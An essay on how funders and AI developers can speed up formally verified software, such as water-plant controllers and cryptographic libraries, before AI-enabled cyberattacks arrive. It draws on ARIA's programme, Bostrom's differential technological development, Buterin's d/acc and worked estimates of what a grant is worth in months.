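In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro had started from a much shorter timeline in *Provably Safe AI*. They took their forecast of human-level AI by 2027 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected superhuman AI a year or two later. They thought even a 10% chance of AI transforming society by 2030 was reason to prepare immediately.

They advised preparing for future tools rather than putting large efforts into building with current ones. They wrote that a team might spend a year on a safe controller for an industrial process when, in two years, an AI could produce a verified one in an afternoon. They recommended work that would still be useful by then, such as libraries of specifications, translations between proof languages, and formal models of mechanical engineering.

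Kevin Buzzard's five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem supports this argument, because AI agents overtook it in 11 days, though they reused some of its files. DARPA's helicopter programme took four and a half years, which suggests that ordinary schedules may be too slow. At that pace, a programme that started in February 2024, when ARIA's did, would finish in August 2028.

Waiting for better tools saves labour, but it doesn't always save time. In Goldhaber and Omohundro's example, the team that starts at once finishes after 12 months, while the team that waits finishes after 24. If an attack may come in the second year, starting at once is worth the extra labour. Waiting brings protection sooner only when the job would take longer with current tools than the wait itself, as it would for a program the size of Linux.

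They also described a hopeful scenario in which groups would adapt Llama 4, a freely available model from Meta, to write verified software and hardware in 2025. The model would spread widely, and the world's software flaws would "rapidly disappear". Cheap proofs about real programs arrived roughly a year later, mostly from proprietary models, and the flaws have not disappeared. The scenario allowed almost no time for writing specifications and installing the results.

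Progress on physical systems was slower. One project they suggested was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic of guaranteed safe AI, bet Goldhaber $10,000 against $1,000 that this wouldn't happen. To win, Goldhaber needs a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then survive expert attempts to pick it until the end of 2027. At those stakes, Goldhaber breaks even with about a 9% chance of winning.

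Goldhaber later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months, but didn't concede because AI might still speed up the work. A better prover would help with only part of the job, since someone must also model the metal, make the lock and decide what counts as picking it. One reader asked whether using a custom-built device would count as picking if it did something surprising but harmless to the lock.

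### Postponed or given up

ARIA says its vision hasn't changed, only the path to it, and much of the technical work supports this. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still included active research on world models and on certificates for AI controllers, though several other theory projects had closed. Ammann's thesis still lists power grids, medical devices and water treatment as possible applications. The general method for physical systems looks postponed, with no date for a working demonstration.

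This programme appears to have abandoned the plan to place powerful AI in general behind gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international agreement has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA changed the purpose stated on its website accordingly, from providing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI" in November 2025 to using AI agents to verify critical systems by mid-2026.

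Critics had doubted the larger plan from the start. One reader of *Provably Safe AI*, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, pointed out that researchers in that field took decades to define much simpler ideas. The reader also asked how verified infrastructure could be an alternative to pausing AI if it didn't deal with AI-designed biological weapons. Omohundro answered that verified infrastructure was a necessary first stage, and that he would welcome a pause but didn't expect one to last. ARIA's change of course makes the reader's question harder to answer, because the programme now focuses on that first stage and has no schedule for the later ones.

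Hatfield-Dodds had declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and argued for combining proofs with experiments and existing safety methods. The programme has moved partly in this direction. The 2024 thesis cited the limits of expert attacks on AI models as a reason to seek proofs. The 2026 call sets aside £2–3 million for expert attacks on a different target, software that already has proofs. It accepts that a specification may be incomplete and that an attacker may find the gaps.

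Rapid AI progress has also made the programme more dependent on the models it set out to guard against. The programme seeks their help with proofs, and also with specifications and world models, which no checker can fully assess. According to Ammann's thesis, how much AI can help still depends on how "aligned and reliable" it is. The thesis leaves open whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

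## Whether investment can change the order

ARIA stopped its competition for a model-training team because it expected AI companies to develop the same skills anyway. Every other funder has to consider this possibility. A grant to build a prover does not help verification arrive before dangerous AI if a company would have built the prover just as soon, or if the grant speeds up dangerous AI by the same amount.

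### The idea of changing the sequence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general strategy differential technological development. He doubted that bans could stop a technology with large commercial potential, and thought that for some weapons a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can affect how quickly different technologies develop, and perhaps which one comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

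Bostrom wanted defences to be in place, not just invented, before many independent powers could attack. By this standard, the hypothetical water plants are not all defended until October 2035, when the last one installs its controller. That is 26 months after the dangerous AI reaches an attacker in August 2033. The prover arrives in January 2030, but its arrival alone doesn't protect any plants. Bostrom also considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it.

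Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for funders, regulators and companies. Its model was clean energy, which governments and companies deliberately advanced to reduce the harm from fossil fuels. The paper covers three kinds of helpful technology, and Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, as locks on nuclear weapons do. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, protect people from it. Substitutes replace it, as solar power replaces coal. Verified software is mainly defensive, since it makes the target harder to attack but doesn't change the attacker's AI.

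The strategy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. In an earlier version of *Differential technology development* (2022), they also wrote that the strategy may still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. That is encouraging for cyber defence, because attackers have used AI in real break-ins since 2025.

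Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience under the name d/acc, or defensive acceleration (the *d* also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential). He argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the pursuit of profit won't automatically produce the technologies that make people safer. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on solar panels, which then became cheap. Buterin also favours defence because where defending is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, people can be safe without giving a central protector great power over them.

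A year later, Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) listed formal verification among the technologies that could both secure Ethereum and protect society from cyberattack, including attack by superintelligent AI. The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that building defences may be enough if strong AI is fifty years away, but if it is three years away, people also have to slow down the danger. He largely accepted this and proposed two ways to slow it, a form of legal liability and an emergency brake on computing power.

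For AI verification, these arguments lead to three questions about any grant:

- Can it speed up protection without speeding up the danger just as much?
- Would the same progress have come as soon without it?
- Will people put the result to use in time?

### Proof skill is hard to buy separately

In 2024, a funder could reasonably have hoped to fund proof skill alone. AlphaProof, the best-known prover of that year, was trained to write Lean proofs and could do little else. By 2026, general models had taken over much of this work. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem ran on a general-purpose research model, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Google DeepMind's newer AlphaProof Nexus has solved long-standing open problems with computer-checked proofs. According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors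 Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, the strongest systems of this kind are typically agentic harnesses, software that lets a model plan, use tools and try again.

In 2025, Galois found it very surprising that Claude Code, a tool for ordinary programming, was good at proving theorems. This is less surprising now, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to fund only defence, because a general model that improves at proofs will probably improve at writing exploits too. Funding raw proof skill is therefore nearly neutral in Bostrom's sense. Sandberg likewise expects the strategy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because they have many unpredictable effects, both good and bad.

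The things people make with a prover can more easily help defenders without helping attackers. An attacker gains almost nothing from a finished proof about a compression library or from a specification for a water controller. A formal model of a processor might help attackers analyse a program, but they can already run the program on a real chip. Failed proofs are riskier because they can reveal bugs. Proof attempts in autumn 2026 exposed hundreds of bugs, and an attacker who saw them before they were fixed could have exploited them. A funder can reduce this risk by requiring teams to fix bugs before publishing.

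### Much of the progress is coming anyway

Three projects give an idea of how much general models have already reduced the work of proof. The start-up Theorem used leading AI models to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean. Ilya Sergey, at the National University of Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs, with help from Claude, according to slides from Lean. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse memory. Category Labs, which published *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026), proved by hand in July 2025 that every transaction accepted by its blockchain can pay its fee. A year later, it estimated how long the same proof would take with AI agents.

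| Project | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook translation (Theorem) | About 2.75 person-years (estimate) | About 2 person-days | About 350 times |
| Move's borrow checker (Lean) | 5–6 months (estimate) | 27 working days | 4–5 times |
| Blockchain fees (Category Labs) | 4 person-weeks | Less than 1 person-week (estimate) | More than 4 times |

Each row compares one measured time with an estimate by people who may be keen on the technology, so the ratios are rough, but the gap between the first two is still informative. The textbook already laid out what to prove, whereas Sergey had to find new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days. Claude handled the repairs and the routine cases. No funder had to pay for a special prover in any of these projects.

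Early in 2026, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* proposed two kinds of project to funders. The first was a high-risk effort to improve AI so drastically that it could verify programs of more than a million lines. The second was to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for adoption. Candidates included libcurl, which transfers data on billions of devices, and Firecracker, which runs many of Amazon's virtual machines. AI companies have since funded much of the first effort themselves. That strengthens the case for funding the second, which needs someone to choose the programs and persuade their users to adopt the verified versions.

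Some research on proof methods is neglected enough to be worth funding. There is still no good framework for verifying concurrent systems such as the multicore seL4, and according to the essay, AI is unlikely to help much with conceptual problems of this kind. A small group working on concurrency might therefore make progress that a larger AI prover wouldn't. Sandberg considers it a good sign when a technology is unglamorous, because extra money can then make more difference.

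It is harder to say whether shared libraries are worth funding. CSLib, a library of computer science in Lean, is intended as a common foundation for teaching, research and verification. Later projects could use its definitions instead of writing their own. But agents have already translated 26 textbooks into Lean, so AI can probably write most of such a library. Funders would do better to pay the experts who choose the definitions and check that they capture the intended concepts.

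### A defence that nobody switches on

Sandberg's chapter gives a cautionary example of protective technology. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from using the weapons. The government required the locks, but the armed forces resented them and were slow to put them into service. Some accounts say officers set the codes to all zeros.

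Verified software can fail in a similar way if people pay for the interesting proofs and leave the dull ones unfinished. Buterin (2026) collects several cases in *Vitalik*, a translated essay about securing Ethereum. In November 2025 a researcher found that a cryptographic library from the verification company Cryspen produced different keys from the same input on different kinds of computer. The library had a verified core, but the error was in code that ran on certain ARM chips, and nobody had finished the proof for that code. In another of the company's libraries, a badly formed message could crash the program.

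Buterin says such failures happen because the team verified only part of the code or forgot to specify a property that mattered. A better prover will help a team verify the rest of the code, but it helps less with a forgotten property, which somebody has to notice. Funding a second team to look for gaps, and engineers to get the program running on every machine its users own, addresses problems that a better prover may not solve.

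### What a grant is worth in months

The water plants can show how much the three questions matter. As before, the numbers are invented. Suppose a grant takes *m* months off a step. A share *a* of this gain would have come without the grant, and a share *s* of the rest is lost because the grant brings the danger forward too. Relative to the danger, protection then comes sooner by

*m* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*) months.

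| The grant pays for | *m* | *a* | *s* | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prover that arrives a year earlier | 12 | 80% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Processor models and proof libraries | 2 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| A specification and world model before the prover arrives | 18 | 20% | 0 | 14.4 |
| Faster installation | 12 | 10% | 0 | 10.8 |

The installation grant might pay for extra crews, which would cut the time needed to fit the controllers from 12 months to six. It might also pay for contracts agreed in advance, which would save another six months. The specification grant would pay engineers to measure how chlorine decays in the pipes and to settle the rules with the regulator while they wait for a prover.

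Without any grants, the plants would be protected 26 months too late. The specification grant alone would cut the delay to 11.6 months, and the installation grant alone would cut it to 15.2. Together they would cut it to less than a month, and adding either of the smaller grants would eliminate it. The prover grant has one of the largest targets, a whole year, but would bring protection forward by only about five weeks.

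These results depend heavily on *a* and *s*. If nobody else were building provers and better provers brought no danger, the same grant would gain the full 12 months. If *s* is 100%, the grant gains nothing, which is Bostrom's neutral case. The share *s* could exceed 100% if training provers speeds up AI in general more than it speeds up proof. At 150%, the grant would leave the plants 1.2 months worse off.

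The prover needed for the small programs that AI could verify by the end of 2026 already exists, so investment can't make it available sooner but can still pay for the other steps.

### Who has paid so far

Governments, charities and companies have tended to fund different things. Some announced a budget, while others reported only how much work a project took.

| Who paid | When | Money or work | Result |
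|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA (HACMS aircraft project) | Flight test in 2017 | $18 million over 4½ years | A quadcopter and a helicopter that withstood attacks through software |
| Microsoft (Project Everest) | From 2016 | About 25 researchers and engineers | Verified cryptography and parsers in wide use |
| OpenAI Foundation | Plan reported in early 2026 | Up to billions of dollars, for resilience of all kinds | Not limited to verification |
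| Anthropic (Project Glasswing) | April 2026 | Up to $100 million of free model use and $4 million in grants | Bug hunting by more than 50 organisations |
| Harmonic | 2025–2026 | Start-up's own work | Olympiad proofs, then a verified C arithmetic library |
| Theorem | February 2026 | About 2 person-days | A textbook translated into Lean |
| Axiom | October 2026 | Staff and dozens of agents for 24 days | The classification of finite simple groups |
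| Anthropic and Theorem | October 2026 | 15 named contributors, a few weeks | Proofs for 239 entry points |
| Google DeepMind | November 2026 | 5 people for 4 weeks | Proofs about Signal's test program |

Companies have produced most of the recent proofs, usually about mathematics or about software that anyone can download. DARPA's current support for defence contractors comes closer to paying for installation. The philanthropic AI for Math Fund supports mathematical work. Its grants risk duplicating what the large laboratories already do if they go to provers, but that risk is smaller for shared libraries.

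Investors have also taken up Buterin's idea. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by defensive acceleration, and its co-founder Matt Clifford called the idea "one of the most important ideas in the world today".

All this spending is small compared with the AI industry. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year. DARPA's $18 million aircraft project, Glasswing's $104 million and ARIA's £59 million (nearly $80 million) add up to about $200 million, which the two companies take in within a day. Revenue is only a rough guide to what the industry spends on AI. The $200 million also leaves out private investment in verification start-ups and the salaries of the laboratories' own teams, which could well exceed that total.

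The OpenAI Foundation could change this by itself, since $1 billion for verification would be five times that $200 million. But verification has to compete for the money with other ways of making society more resilient.

Funding also has to go to the right software. Buterin, who has helped design ways to pay for public goods, describes how one of them, quadratic funding, went wrong. It favours projects with many small donors, so it became a popularity contest in which programs that people see on their screens did well and the obscure libraries underneath them got nothing. Those libraries are often the most worth verifying, because thousands of other programs depend on them.

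In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, each juror answers a narrow question about which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. AI models fill in the many comparisons that jurors don't have time for, and the scheme uses the combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers. The questions are narrow because people judge large quantities badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. A verification fund could use the same method to rank libraries, though it would also have to consider how hard each one is to verify and whether its maintainers would accept the result.

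### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can also change the order by keeping a dangerous model from attackers while defenders use it, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Policy researchers call this differential access. In their scheme, the developer tests how much a model could help an attacker and then chooses how widely to release it:

- If the model adds little danger, the developer releases it openly and encourages defenders to use it, perhaps with subsidies.
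- If the danger is moderate, the developer checks who its customers are and limits what each of them can do.
- If the model could give anyone the powers of a national intelligence agency, only a few carefully vetted defenders get it, perhaps under supervision.

Choosing which defenders receive the model is difficult because the organisations that most need help may be the least able to use it. A large software supplier has security engineers, and its repairs protect millions of customers. A water company matters just as much to its city, but it may have nobody who can run the model or protect it from theft. A trusted operator could instead use the model to attack the company's systems in a controlled test and report what it found. The company would not need to hold the model, but it would still have to make the repairs.

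Attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way and differ only in what they do next, so no filter can separate their skills cleanly. A model that refuses to write exploits is less useful to criminals, but also to an engineer who needs a working exploit to convince colleagues that a bug is real. Attackers may also get similar abilities from a stolen model, or from an open-weight one a few months later, and the defenders who were refused will have lost time they could have used to prepare.

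Early access suits software that its owner can update quickly. Mozilla's burst of repairs to Firefox showed that even a few weeks of early access can be valuable. In the invented timetable, the dangerous AI appears in January 2033 and reaches an attacker seven months later. Early access alone would protect the water plants only if the developers kept the AI from every attacker for 33 months, until October 2035. That seems very unlikely, because open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only six to seven months on cyber tasks.

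Defenders could make a short head start last longer by spending part of it on proofs, because a proof still holds when a stronger model arrives, whereas bug hunting has to start again. They would have to finish the repairs and get people to install them before the model became public.

### Slowing the danger further

Buterin's emergency brake would provide much more time. Each large AI computer would contain a chip that stops it unless it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies. The signatures would work for all the machines or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

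Sandberg's history of bans suggests why Buterin chose hardware. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions, and to fail when the technology is small and easy to move. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but code crossed borders too easily. A finished AI model is also just a file, but the data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide. Demand for AI is enormous, however, and many governments would have to agree, so the brake meets only the first of Sandberg's conditions.

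If a two-year pause began after the prover arrived but before the dangerous AI did, it would cut the water plants' delay from 26 months to two months. An earlier pause would also delay the prover, so it would help only if people used the time to write specifications and prepare for installation. Buterin regards any pause as temporary, because five years from now a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

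Legal liability would instead put pressure on the slowest step. Buterin suggests making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and causes a catastrophe with it. The water company would then have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to install a safer controller, and its insurer would have a reason to ask about it. The rule would cost a funder very little, but it would be a weaker deterrent for a small utility that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm of poisoning a city.

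### Would companies pay anyway?

A sceptic could say that verification no longer needs donations. Keles reported in November 2026 that the number of verification start-ups had "skyrocketed" and that leading developers of AI coding tools were talking about verification. Growing fear of cyberattack has also made proofs more valuable to customers. In 2026 two non-profits, BAIF and the Lean FRO, announced Signal Shot, which Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes as a challenge to the community to verify Signal's protocol and app. Google DeepMind's own proofs about Signal followed that November, so donors who had paid for the same proofs would have gained little.

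Companies may soon have reason to use proofs for speed as well as security. Buterin's 2026 essay describes evm-asm, a project to write Ethereum's central program directly in the processor's own instructions. Such code can run very fast but is hard to read, so the project aims to prove that the fast code behaves exactly like a second version written for clarity. People would check the readable version and run the fast one. If AI can do this routinely, some firms will adopt verified code to save computing time.

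This demand will reach some systems much sooner than others. Cloud companies, chip designers and cryptocurrency firms can expect to profit from proofs. A town's water company gains no customers by verifying its controller, and no single firm gains enough from a shared library to keep its proof up to date for everyone. DeepMind's proofs also left out the Signal app, which is part of the Signal Shot challenge. A funder can look for these gaps by asking companies what they plan to verify and funding work on the systems they leave out.

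Solar power is an encouraging precedent, but it is also a stronger argument for funding deployment than for funding invention. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so buying panels made them cheaper. Paying for many verified controllers might lower their price too, because the second plant's specification could reuse much of the first one's. That depends on how similar the plants are, and nobody has measured how the price of verified systems changes as more are built.

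### Do better provers speed up AI?

Training on proofs may improve a model's reasoning in general, so money meant for defence could bring the danger sooner. A charity's grant is probably too small, compared with AI companies' budgets, to affect the pace of general AI much. But the same models now do both general reasoning and proofs, so such a grant is probably also too small to speed up provers.

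Investment works better for projects that AI companies neglect. A few million dollars could pay for a formal model of a common industrial controller without making any AI more capable. Benchmarks are a less clear case. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends more of them for both specifications and proofs, to give developers a target, but developers can also train on them, which could make AI more capable. A benchmark for specifications seems safer than one for proofs, because AI is worse at writing specifications and defenders need that skill more than attackers do. However, AI that is better at inferring what a program should do will also be better at finding where it fails.

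Buterin's hope is for the longer term. In his 2026 essay, he treats AI's skill at finding bugs as a transitional problem, after which defenders will be in a better position than ever. Mozilla has said something similar about its own software. They may be right, since a program contains a limited number of bugs and a proof can rule out whole classes of them. But that later advantage would not prevent a catastrophe during the transition, and general progress in AI does little to shorten the parts of the transition that depend on budgets and building work.

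### Other uses for the same money

Verification may also draw people and money away from work on making AI itself safe. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but argues that they can't replace this work. Machine learning will keep outperforming explicit programs at some tasks, and people will use it for them. Society also can't rely on keeping AI as a tool that only answers questions, because someone will ask it what to do next, carry out the answer and repeat, and this loop makes it an agent. Verified software can limit what the agent breaks into without changing what it tries to do.

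How much verification competes with AI safety research depends on where the money comes from. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI systems with provable properties to building proof tools, so in that case one did replace the other. If a water regulator or a bank pays for verification out of its security budget, AI safety research loses nothing. Many of the people are different too, since an engineer who knows how pumps fail is unlikely to have been studying the inside of language models. Hatfield-Dodds favours a portfolio of approaches because the field is so young. Sandberg adds that funders don't all have to agree, because a useful defence needs only one of them to pay for it.

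Within cyber defence, formal verification competes more directly with other measures. Buterin credits the long decline in software flaws to many improvements, including safer languages, better testing and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a break-in spreads less far. The Mozilla post that Buterin quotes never mentions formal verification. If a water company's staff all share one password, changing it this week will protect the company more than a proof that arrives in five years. The company could change the password and still start measuring its chlorine, which takes time that a later grant can't shorten.
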